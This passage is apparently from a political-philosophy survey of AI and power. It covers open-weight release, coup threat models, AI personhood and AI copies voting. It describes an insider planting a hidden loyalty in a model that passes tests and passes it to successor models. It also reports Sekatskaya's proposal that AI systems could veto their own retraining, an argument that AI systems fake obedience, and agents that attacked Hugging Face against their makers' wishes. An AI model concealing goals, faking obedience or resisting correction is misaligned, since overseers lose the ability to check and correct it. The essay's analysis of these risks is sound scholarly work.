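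Anyone can download published weights, but not everyone can run the model at home. Kimi has nearly three trillion parameters. Even if each took up only half a byte, the weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which would require nearly twenty AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university, a government or a well-funded criminal gang can afford that, and other people can rent access from a company that has the machines. Publishing weights therefore gives many more people control over a model, but it doesn't change who controls the machines. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Nvidia took 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026.

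The US government has so far treated open models more leniently than closed ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models would exclude open ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might review open models later if their abilities jumped. The exemption looks backwards, because nobody can withdraw an open model after a mistake. It makes more sense if officials have already tested a closed model of similar ability, though that test may have relied on safeguards that users of an open model can remove.

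No government can decide the matter alone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If the US government had stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, people could still have downloaded Kimi, which does better on most public tests. Ergo's release therefore added little danger on its own, and it spread little power except to organisations that cannot or will not use a Chinese model.

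### How a few people could take control and keep it

If software replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, seizing a country also becomes easier. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes three ways in which someone might use military AI to stage a coup:

- A government trains the systems to obey the head of state rather than the law, so the head of state can turn them against the constitution.
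- An insider gives a model a secret loyalty. The model passes its tests and does its work, but it serves the insider. Engineers use it to help build the next model, which inherits the loyalty, and eventually the army buys one.
- A company or state with far better hacking tools disables or takes over many military systems at once.

The force need not be large, since small groups of soldiers have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army to stay in its barracks. A group might also become so rich that it could ignore the government, or control so much of the information people receive that they never organise against it.

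Stead and Hobbs count a case as extreme only if AI helps a few people acquire power, they use it to disempower most others, and the result becomes too entrenched to reverse. The last condition separates these cases from ordinary dictatorships. Spain, for example, held free elections within two years of Franco's death in 1975. A government run by AI could go on carrying out a dead ruler's wishes, and citizens could not bring it down by striking if it did not need their work.

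This is speculation, and 80,000 Hours gives several reasons to doubt it. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, armies may test their systems well, and most people with power would lose out if one rival took everything. Open models are also a partial safeguard, because a company whose competitors are three months behind has little time to use its lead, although three months could be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

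The political economist Andy Hall argues that people mean at least three things by "AI dictatorship" (reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*, 2026). The first is a company too powerful for anyone to regulate or resist. Two founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, feared this in 2017, when they warned Elon Musk against a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. The second is a government that uses AI to watch and control people so well that opposition becomes impossible. The third is an AI system that humans cannot stop from pursuing its own goals. Hall sees unchecked power in all three, but thinks that people who confuse them will struggle to see which kind of governance would help.

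Hall is right to separate these dangers, because releasing a model's weights affects each one differently. Release helps against a dominant company by giving customers and rivals an alternative. It can help either a government or its opponents. Dissidents can use a model that the state does not control, but the police of a small dictatorship can run the same model on their camera feeds, and no supplier can refuse them as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. In the case of a rogue AI system, release lets outsiders examine the weights for signs of trouble, but nobody could find and delete every copy.

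Central control has the same problem, since a law that puts officials inside AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for the officials to do so. Hall is also unimpressed by companies' promises to restrain themselves. He describes the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution as "enlightened absolutism, written down", because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes.

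### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument for central control. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

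Nuclear weapons require rare material and large factories, but nobody knew they would be so hard to make until physicists had done the work. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from sand and a microwave oven. If only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be 8,000 people worldwide. Assuming each of them tried once and independently, the police would have to stop more than 99.99% of the attempts for an even chance that none succeeded.

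Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent people from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. An open-weight model that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus would be dangerous for these reasons.

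Bostrom considers four responses: restrict the technology, change people's motives, police everyone very effectively, or govern the whole world effectively. The first two seem unlikely to be enough. For the third, Bostrom describes a device that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send recordings to software that alerts officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend building this, but claims that if the hypothesis is true, there is a strong reason for such a system, and people would have to weigh that reason against the system's dangers.

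The oldest of several liberal objections is that the protector may be worse than the threat. John Locke mocked the idea that people who feared polecats and foxes would seek safety by letting lions eat them. Judith Shklar argues in *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) that a liberal's first concern should be the cruelty that powerful people inflict on weak ones, and that governments have the greatest means of inflicting it. A worldwide network of cameras would be a better instrument of tyranny than any built before. Bostrom suggests that it might stay switched off until an emergency, but republicans would still object, because they oppose unchecked power even when it is not used.

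Another objection is that nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and a government could use the mere possibility to justify almost any intrusion. Bostrom can reply that anyone who waits for proof will get it too late to prevent the harm. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how much freedom people should give up for a danger of unknown size.

Liberals can also propose narrower controls. Companies that make DNA to order could check what their customers are buying, which would stop many amateurs without requiring anyone to wear a camera. Bostrom would welcome this, but his hypothesis is about technologies for which such measures fail, so the disagreement is partly about how many of those there will be. Finding and repairing flaws looks promising against cyberattacks, but it is much less certain that defenders could keep up with engineered diseases.

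### Lazar's way out

Lazar fears that centralising authority to guard against AI's worst risks could badly undermine liberal democratic values, and asks how to advance safely without concentrating power too much.

Lazar thinks part of the answer is to change whom AI works for. A shopping website's agent might steer customers towards whatever earns the website most. Lazar calls systems like this platform agents and wants people to have agent advocates instead, which would act for their users and assert their core liberal rights. An agent advocate might, for example, refuse to give the police its user's messages without a warrant. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), by Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Lazar, sets out the policies this requires: public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms do not own, common standards for safety and for connecting to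 other services, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

These proposals would help most against companies and would do little against a general who already controlled the army's machines. They also leave open who should hold the weights. If an advocate runs on a company's model, the company can change the advocate's loyalties with an update. If it runs on weights that the user has downloaded, the user can remove the safeguards that stop it from helping to make a weapon. A public body, forbidden by law to interfere with an agent's duty to its user, could hold the weights and keep the safeguards, but citizens would then have to trust that body.

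Some measures reduce both dangers. 80,000 Hours suggests auditing models for hidden aims, whether a person planted them or they arose in training. It also suggests that when public release is unsafe, developers could share their best models with several trusted institutions, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no single group has an ability everyone else lacks. These are good reasons not to assume that every gain in safety reduces freedom. But developers still have to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and sometimes reducing one danger will increase the other.

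### One choice, three methods

Suppose a developer has to choose between closed and open release, and everyone agrees on the chances. Closed release carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody and a 4% chance of tyranny. Open release carries a 3% chance of the catastrophe and a 1% chance of tyranny. These numbers are invented, and the two outcomes cannot both happen.

| Method | Closed release | Open release | Choice |
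|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chances | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Open |
| Count catastrophe as five times as bad | 5 + 4 = 9 | 15 + 1 = 16 | Closed |
| Strict priority to avoiding catastrophe | 1% | 3% | Closed |
| Strict priority to avoiding tyranny | 4% | 1% | Open |
| Allow at most 2% of either | Too much tyranny | Too much catastrophe | Neither |

Under **strict priority**, the second aim counts only when the options are equal on the first. This rule is simple, and it keeps the first aim from being traded away bit by bit. But two policies almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the second aim would hardly ever count. Someone who gave strict priority to preventing catastrophe would accept a 90% chance of tyranny to cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%.

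**Thresholds** avoid this by setting a ceiling on each danger. Regulators often work this way, and a ceiling can push them to look for a better option. If developers first gave a model to auditors and the people who defend important networks, then published the weights six months later, the chance of each danger might be 1.5%, which is below both ceilings. But somebody has to set the ceilings. With a limit of 5%, both original options would pass, and the method would give no way to choose between them. A 2% limit also treats 1.9% and 2.1% as completely different, though hardly anyone could tell them apart.

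**Weighing** the two dangers requires deciding how bad one is relative to the other. If a catastrophe is *w* times as bad as tyranny, closed release scores *w* + 4 and open release scores 3*w* + 1, where a lower score is better. The scores are equal when *w* is 1.5, and closed release is better when *w* is higher. People who think a catastrophe is three times as bad and people who think it is fifty times as bad can therefore agree on closed release without settling their difference.

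But that agreement depends on the estimates. If the chance of catastrophe under open release were 1.5% instead of 3%, the two options would be equal at *w* = 6, and someone who counted catastrophe as five times as bad would switch to open release. Forecasters disagree about AI's dangers by much more than that.

### Where an exchange rate could come from

A theory with one basic value seems well placed to supply the rate, because it can measure both dangers in the same unit. For a utilitarian, that unit is well-being. A catastrophe that kills everyone takes away all the well-being they would have had. If tyranny lasts for the rest of their lives and takes away half of it, the catastrophe is twice as bad. That is more than 1.5 times, so the utilitarian chooses closed release. If tyranny took away three-quarters, the catastrophe would be only a third worse, and the utilitarian would choose open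 release. The break-even point is two-thirds. It stays the same when future generations are counted, provided the tyranny lasts as long as humanity would have. A tyranny that ended after twenty years would weigh much less against extinction.

The utilitarian approach tells people what they would have to find out, which is more than most theories do. But it implies that a comfortable tyranny is barely a loss. If AI made everyone rich and the rulers left people alone in their private lives, a utilitarian might find that tyranny reduced their well-being by a twentieth. A catastrophe would then be twenty times as bad, and the case for keeping the weights closed would be overwhelming. Many people would object that losing all say in how they are governed is a serious wrong even if they stay content.

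Republicans have the opposite difficulty. They can explain what is wrong with the comfortable tyranny, and they can partly compare it with open release, because thousands of strangers who could kill at will would also dominate people. They might reasonably argue about which form of domination is worse. But an accidental catastrophe involves no domination, so a republican would need another value to explain why eight billion deaths matter.

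Rawls's order of priority does not settle the matter either. It puts basic liberties before income, but both dangers threaten basic liberties. A tyrant would abolish free speech and the vote, and extinction would end them too.

So it is easy to derive a rate from a single value that fully captures both losses, but critics will say that well-being and non-domination each leave out something that matters. Someone who holds several values has no formula, but could still defend closed release by arguing that a catastrophe is clearly more than one and a half times as bad as tyranny. Most people can similarly tell that losing a leg is worse than losing a toe without knowing how many toes a leg equals. The judgement becomes much harder when tyranny might be permanent.

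The numbers also don't account for timing. A developer can publish a model's weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are out. This favours waiting, unless the delay lets a few people build a lead that is just as hard to undo.

Even if most developers agreed on a rate, their agreement might not decide what happened. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains why. If ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. The other 65% of the time, at least one releases its model, and the caution of the rest no longer makes much difference.

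## AI systems as citizens or rulers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model. If the model were a citizen, each copy might claim a vote. Several American states have tried to prevent this by denying AI systems legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties under the law. But legal personhood does not always include the right to vote. A company is a legal person that can own a building and be sued by its customers, but it cannot vote.

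### Laws against AI personhood

In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any kind of machine from the meaning of "person". The two chambers passed it by 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors cited candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office, companies that had appointed AI chief executives, and teenagers who had formed unhealthy attachments to chatbots that encouraged self-harm. The law gives officials a reason to keep a chatbot off the ballot, but it does little for the teenagers. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out that a child will probably experience a chatbot the same way whatever its legal status.

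The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, goes much further. It would make AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" of state law, unable to marry, own property, run a company or bear liability. Owners and users would be responsible for any harm, and calling a system "aligned" would not excuse them. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. One witness who testified in its favour was from the Alliance for Secure AI, which later joined the lawsuit to halt frontier AI.

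Claggett believes that AI will never be sentient and argues that God made only humans in his image, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Under Rawls's idea of public reason, this religious belief cannot by itself justify a basic law, because reasonable citizens of other faiths or none do not share it. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma argued that companies should not be able to shift the blame for accidents onto their software, a reason any citizen could accept. But the liability clauses in Ohio's bill would prevent this just as well without a declaration about sentience.

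According to AI Frontiers, legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, and four of those states have enacted them. The laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no legal rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from granting any. That could be a mistake if the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are right that advanced AI agents should be able to own property and make contracts. An agent with its own goals would need money and computing power, so a court could deter it by threatening to take them away. This argument supports giving AI systems a legal status similar to a company's rather than a citizen's.

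Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some inner experience within a decade. The objection is fair, because an expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the laws. But legislators can already repeal them, so it is an exaggeration to say that the laws close the question permanently.

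### Persons who feel nothing

Both supporters and opponents of moral status for AI usually assume that it depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system that felt nothing at all could still be a person. They rely on *Political Liberalism* (1993), in which Rawls says that full and equal members of society have two "moral powers":

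- A sense of justice is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them, even when breaking them would pay.
- A conception of the good is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

Rawls left out any theory of the mind or soul because reasonable citizens disagree about such theories. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore ask whether a being could exercise the two moral powers without feeling anything.

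Rawls worried about citizens who keep the rules only while it suits them. Committed citizens would keep the rules even if the balance of power shifted in their favour. A machine could be reliable in this way, even though acting from rules, unlike understanding and applying them, sounds like a matter of feeling. Researchers could test for this reliability by putting the machine in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others. But a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave better than usual, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge.

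For the second power, they give the example of an artist who cares only about the work, not about being happy. Rawls would still say the artist has a conception of the good. An AI system might similarly aim to learn as much as it can or to help people in need, and its life could go better or worse by that standard.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any current system qualifies as a person. Language models can reason well about morality but act inconsistently, and they call the idea that a model could pursue its own view of a good life as a human does "presently fanciful". They expect artificial persons to appear only if developers deliberately design systems with both powers.

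### The case for requiring sentience

People who tie moral status to sentience can reply that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. A spreadsheet, for example, doesn't benefit from showing a profit. The artist who doesn't care about happiness is a poor counterexample, because she still sees the canvas and becomes absorbed or frustrated. If she had no experiences like these, it would be hard to say whose life was going well.

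Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that, on several respectable theories, a life can go well through achievement or satisfied desires, whether or not these feel like anything, and that a liberal state should not take sides between theories of welfare. This is a good argument against writing one such theory into law, but it is less neutral than it looks. Citizens that feel nothing would take a share of votes and money from people who may reasonably believe that there is nobody there to receive it, so a state that ignores sentience has in practice decided against those people.

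A better argument for artificial persons is based on cooperation. Suppose AI systems work alongside people for years, follow every rule and help make the country rich. When they ask for a share, people tell them that they will get nothing because they have no feelings, and that no argument they offer could change this. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar put it, "you may put in but you cannot take out." Unlike a tractor, which nobody owes a share, these systems can propose fair terms and keep them. The main dispute is whether that ability is enough to give them a claim.

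Basing moral status on sentience also protects beings whom Rawls's definition leaves out. A dog lacks the moral powers, and so may a person with a severe intellectual disability. Rawls thought a child's potential was enough but put off the harder cases, which philosophers such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum consider a serious failing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can accept that sentient beings deserve protection from suffering, while reserving the claims of citizens for those with the moral powers. That division is sensible, but it bases moral status on two separate things.

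The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes avoiding the problem by building only AI systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, this would not be enough, because a system that was clearly not conscious could still be a person.

### Revise, reject, extend or rethink

Anyone who finds an unfeeling citizen absurd could add a sentience requirement to Rawls's definition of a citizen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think every version of this requirement would go wrong. If any sentience were enough, an upgrade that made a machine as sentient as a shrimp would at once turn it from an object into a full citizen. If the law required human levels of sentience, it would exclude a machine as sentient as a dolphin. If rights increased with sentience, people who feel little pleasure or pain would have lesser rights than others.

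The last result is appalling, but the shrimp example proves less than it seems to. When a status has several requirements, the last one to be met appears to make all the difference. An immigrant may become eligible for citizenship by living in a country for one more day, but nobody concludes that citizenship depends only on a day's residence.

Another option, which Lazar briefly defended in 2023, is to reject Rawls's conception and adopt one that openly depends on a theory of the mind. The state would then impose a doctrine that citizens could reasonably reject. This is a serious problem for a Rawlsian but not for a utilitarian, because utilitarianism doesn't require the state to avoid such doctrines.

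A society could extend its existing rights to artificial persons with small adjustments, such as maintenance in place of health care. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject this because artificial persons would live so differently from humans. They tentatively prefer to rethink what persons owe one another when some of them are artificial. On this view, artificial persons would have valid claims, but not necessarily the same ones as humans. Following the philosopher G. A. Cohen, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect to need more basic principles that hold even when the facts change, but they do not say what rules would follow from those principles.

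### Equality among persons who can copy themselves

AI citizens or rulers would change what Rawls calls the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which principles of justice are both possible and needed. In these conditions, people live at the same time in the same territory. Their abilities are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and the others can block anyone's plans by uniting. Resources are scarce enough that people gain by cooperating, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down.

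Rawls took this idea from David Hume, who in 1751 imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them. Hume thought humans should treat these creatures gently but, without rough equality, would not owe them justice. If artificial persons became powerful enough, humans could be in the position of Hume's creatures.

Three abilities could upset the balance even if artificial persons were no cleverer than humans:

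- **Copying.** A human who wants a thousand allies has to persuade them. An artificial person with enough computing power could make them.
- **Merging.** Suppose one of ten copies commits fraud and then all ten merge into one. Punishing the merged system would punish nine innocent copies along with the guilty one, but sparing it would give every fraudster a way to escape.
- **Indefinite survival.** An artificial person who invested $10,000 at 3% a year would have about $71 million after 300 years. Universities and foundations can also last for centuries, but the law restricts what they may do with their money.

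Scarcity would also change, because artificial persons would compete with humans for electricity but would not need food or housing. They might eventually need nothing that humans produce. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Aristotle's remark that a god does not need to live in a city, and ask whether artificial persons would have any reason to accept shared rules.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues that claims of justice do not depend on strength. People with severe disabilities have such claims, she says, even if they could never enforce them or repay what others spend on meeting them. If she is right, humans would keep their claims against much stronger artificial persons, but would have to rely on those persons' sense of justice to have them honoured.

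### A thousand copies in one election

Suppose a town has 900 human voters and one artificial citizen. The town has to decide whether scarce river water should go to local farms or to the data centre that runs the artificial citizen. The humans favour the farms by 600 to 300. Before the election, the artificial citizen makes a thousand copies of itself.

If every copy of the AI system has a vote, the data centre wins by 1,301 to 600. Just 300 copies would have been enough, and they could merge again the next morning. Anyone who could afford the computing power could decide the election by running enough copies.

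The town could allow one vote for each original system, and the farms would then win by 600 to 301. This seems right while the copies are exact duplicates, because counting the same judgement 1,001 times adds nothing. But suppose the copies then live apart for ten years. One works as a nurse and now supports the farmers, and another has joined a church. Each now has its own sense of justice and its own view of a good life, yet only one of the 1,001 has a vote. Letting them share that vote would be hardly better, since each would have about a thousandth of it.

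A waiting period before new copies could vote would help. Parents also create new voters, but it takes them eighteen years and the children often disagree with them. A similar wait would give copies time to diverge and would prevent a sudden surge of new voters before an election. It would not stop a system that expected to run for centuries and was prepared to wait, or a company that made a thousand new copies every year. AI Frontiers raises this worry about companies and suggests that legislators could ban AI voting without ruling out every kind of legal status. A ban would wrong nobody while no system qualifies as a person, but it would be much harder to defend if one did.

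The most promising rule is probably a limit on copying. Although requiring humans to get a licence before having children would be outrageous, an artificial person with a sense of justice could see why its neighbours would never accept a system in which one citizen can create a majority by copying itself. The limit would also protect public money. If each citizen received $1,030 a year, roughly the first dividend from Sanders's proposed fund, an original and a thousand copies would collect more than $1 million a year.

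Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions and deal with each other as nations do. Artificial persons could then not outvote humans by copying themselves, but the two groups would still have to agree about the river.

### A contract with AI systems

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, would give AI systems rights for a more practical reason. She argues that if developers threaten to retrain or delete advanced systems that disobey, the systems will learn to fake obedience. She proposes instead a "Synthetic Social Contract", under which humans and AI systems would both gain by cooperating. Systems that met her conditions for agency would need legal personhood and the right to develop their own characters by changing their own weights, and nobody could alter them without their consent.

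Granting those rights to the wrong system would be dangerous. A developer who discovered that a system was deceiving its users would need the system's permission to retrain it. The contract could allow a court to confine the system without retraining it, as courts imprison people without operating on their brains. But confinement would be difficult if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

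A contract based on mutual advantage is also stable only while both sides benefit. An AI system that no longer needed anything from humans would have little reason to keep to the contract unless it cared about fairness or about people for their own sake. Sekatskaya hopes that AI systems will come to share human values, but an exchange of benefits cannot guarantee that they will.

### Rost's test for a superintelligent authority

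An AI system could also gain power without becoming a citizen, if governments appointed it to an office. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a system far more capable than any person or institution, with one limited job, such as checking whether countries are complying with a treaty. Governments keep their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and applies six conditions that any such authority should meet.

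| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains its decisions and faces sanctions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Fails, needs new theory |
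| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, better design might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Fails, better design might help |

Subsidiarity fails because the AI system would do almost everything better than existing institutions. Legislatures might hand it one task at a time, each by a proper vote, until they had little left to decide. Independent judges could enforce limits on its mandate. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on a single system. Several systems that checked one another might solve this dependence.

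Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination are a different case because existing theories of both assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending. Its makers kept its workings secret, but people could have understood them. With a superintelligent system, people might see every step of its reasoning and still be unable to follow it. Its decisions would then fail to meet public reason's requirement that citizens be able to assess the reasons for them.

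Republican theorists usually respond to domination by narrowing an official's powers or replacing the official. Rost argues that no such reform removes domination if it comes from the gap in ability between people and an AI system. This gap also weakens several safeguards at once. A secretive central bank may still have to answer to a legislature that can judge its performance, but people who could not understand a superintelligent system would also struggle to judge its performance or challenge its decisions.

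### What existing rule by experts suggests

Most voters cannot follow a central bank's economic models, but they can put up with expert rule partly because they can see some of its results and partly because other experts can check the rest. In 2021, officials at the US Federal Reserve described rising inflation as "transitory", but by June 2022 it had reached 9.1%. Voters could see that prices had kept rising, and economists outside the bank could explain to Congress what its officials had missed. For an AI ruler, the crucial comparison may therefore be with whoever checks it rather than with ordinary citizens.

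This makes Rost's conclusion less convincing for some tasks. Suppose the system reports that a country has hidden a weapons plant under a particular hill. Nobody may be able to follow how it reached this conclusion, but inspectors can go and dig. They would have much more trouble discovering a plant that the system had chosen not to report. They could not check in time whether the system was right that sanctions today would prevent a war in twenty years. Rost accepts that such a system should be used only where people can judge it by its results.

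Other AI systems could act as the outside experts, but if two of them disagreed about the war, people would still have to decide which to believe. If both had learned from the same data, their agreement would not be much more reassuring.

Existing experts are also restrained by other people's power. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a European Commission proposal for a law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked support among governments, not because the parliaments were right. People can also dominate others of similar intelligence. British officials were no cleverer than the Indians they ruled, but Indians could not vote them out. People might therefore be able to restrain a much cleverer AI system if they kept control of its electricity and of everyone who carried out its orders. Rost doubts that such formal powers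 would be enough, because the system might find ways around them.

It is also unclear that either failure calls for a new theory. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2016, when it allowed COMPAS to inform a judge's sentence but not to determine it. Existing theory also gives a clear answer, though it may disappoint people who hoped for better government. Rawls and Pettit would both conclude that a ruler has no right to rule if nobody can assess its reasons or effectively challenge it.

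Rost responds to the objection that democratic standards were bound to reject an AI ruler by arguing that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions. This supports using the standards as a test, but it does not show that they need replacing. People would need a new theory to justify appointing an AI ruler, or to decide which orders to obey if one already governed them.

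## Do the problems share a common structure?

The same four questions apply to the strangest of the seven cases, a superintelligent ruler, and to the most ordinary, a city deciding whose welfare application to investigate.

| Case | Who holds the power? | Whom does it affect, and how? | What is wrong? | What would remedy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Officials, and to a lesser degree their supplier | Anyone on camera or in data the state can buy | Officials can watch and interfere at will, often in secret | Warrants, a legal definition of mass surveillance, an independent inspector |
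| Amsterdam's welfare model | The city government | Applicants, some of whom face needless investigations | Officials chose who would bear the errors without a vote, and the errors fell unevenly | A public vote on the measure of fairness, better trials, a way to contest a score |
| Lost work | Nobody in particular, since employers and customers decide separately | Workers, including foreign ones, who lose pay, bargaining power and standing | Owners receive the gains while others bear the losses | A public stake in AI, shorter hours, a common tax among poorer countries |
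| Frontier AI | The executives of a few companies | Everyone alive, and perhaps future people | Executives set the danger for people who never agreed to it, and may set it too high | A public limit on risk, a duty to disclose, outside testing |
| Gradual disempowerment | At first nobody, later perhaps the owners of AI or AI itself | Most people, who lose influence over the economy, culture and the state | People lose collective control, even if they stay comfortable | Early agreement on which decisions to keep in human hands |
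| Open-weight models | The developer until release, then anyone with enough computers | Victims of misuse, or people living under whoever keeps the model | Either choice exposes others to a danger they did not choose | Release in stages, starting with auditors and defenders |
| AI citizens or rulers | Legislators and developers now, perhaps AI systems later | Artificial persons without rights, or humans whom they outvote or rule | A society shuts out a person, or submits to a ruler nobody can check | Limits on copying, narrow mandates, tests for the abilities of a citizen |

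### The argument that companies are the common cause

In *We are fighting a shared battle*, Futerman (2023) tried to reconcile two groups of AI critics by arguing that they had the same opponent. One group worried about biased and unreliable software already in use, and the other about a future system that might kill everyone.

An AI system can harm people only if someone builds it and puts it to use, so every harm begins with a human choice. Futerman held that a handful of companies make the choices that matter, with almost no oversight, however capable their models are. If language models were what some critics call "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together without understanding them, the companies would be selling shoddy software that misjudges people. If the models were close to superintelligence, the companies would be risking everyone's lives. In either case, Futerman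 concluded, the answer is to curb the companies' power and slow or stop their research.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, makes a broader case in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that the usual way to improve a model has been to add data and computing power, so the firms that already had most of both came to dominate the field. Newcomers depend on those firms for computers and access to customers, which is why OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser. The institute traces a wide range of harms to this concentration of power, including close monitoring of workers, prices tailored to each customer's data, and welfare offices that use AI to cut costs. It says AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". The institute also doubted that the technology worked well. That doubt is much harder to maintain now than in 2025, but the argument about power does not depend on it.

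The same concentration could also make a catastrophe more likely. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that anyone who came to dominate the economy through AI would have had to set aside safety and accountability. That is plausible in a winner-take-all race, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a company can also win customers, especially hospitals and banks, by being trusted to be careful.

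### Public bodies, competition and disobedient systems

Amsterdam, not an AI company, decided whom the city would investigate. The city chose the data and the measure of fairness, and its caseworkers had their own biases before the software existed. In the Pentagon dispute, it was the company that refused to help with surveillance.

The AI Now Institute can reply that governments often act with companies' help. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the example of Amazon's Ring doorbells. More than 2,000 American police departments had formed partnerships with Ring, and emails showed its staff advising officers on how to persuade reluctant residents to share their footage. Private cameras can normalize surveillance that the police could not lawfully run themselves. But the company and the police cause this surveillance jointly.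 If Ring had closed down, the police would still have wanted the footage and could have looked for another seller.

A reader of Futerman's essay made a similar point about national governments. The reader argued that campaigners have held back some technologies for decades, but only ones that governments did not consider a core national interest, and both the United States and China consider AI one. Futerman answered that private companies were building the largest models, and that neither government was likely to accept this challenge to its power. The Pentagon dispute partly supports both of them. The department treated Anthropic as a rival power, but it wanted the model with fewer restrictions and never asked the company to stop building it.

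Competition is harder to blame on the companies, because it limits what each of them can do. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their ratings. Competition between developers and between states tied for the most severe risk.

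Removing a powerful company would help if its power were the cause, but in a race its rivals would take its place. A monopoly would end the race, but only by concentrating power further. The AI Now Institute partly answers this by arguing that companies exaggerate the contest with China to escape regulation. That may well be true, but it does not explain the illustrator's lost income, which results from the choices of thousands of customers who do no lobbying.

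Some AI systems also do things their makers did not want, as when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 earlier lists and sorts most of them by cause. The descriptions attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and the rest involve both or are unclear. They present 35% as intended and 35% as unintended. These percentages reflect what people have written about, not how often the harms occur, and the lists rarely explain how people and software can cause harm together.

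A useful account of the cause has to help with choosing a remedy. Futerman could attribute the 42% to the companies, since somebody built every one of those systems, but only in the sense that car makers cause every road accident. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A greedy laboratory needs stricter rules, while a careful and fully supervised one could still lose control of a system because nobody yet knows how to prevent it, and so needs better science or a reason to wait.

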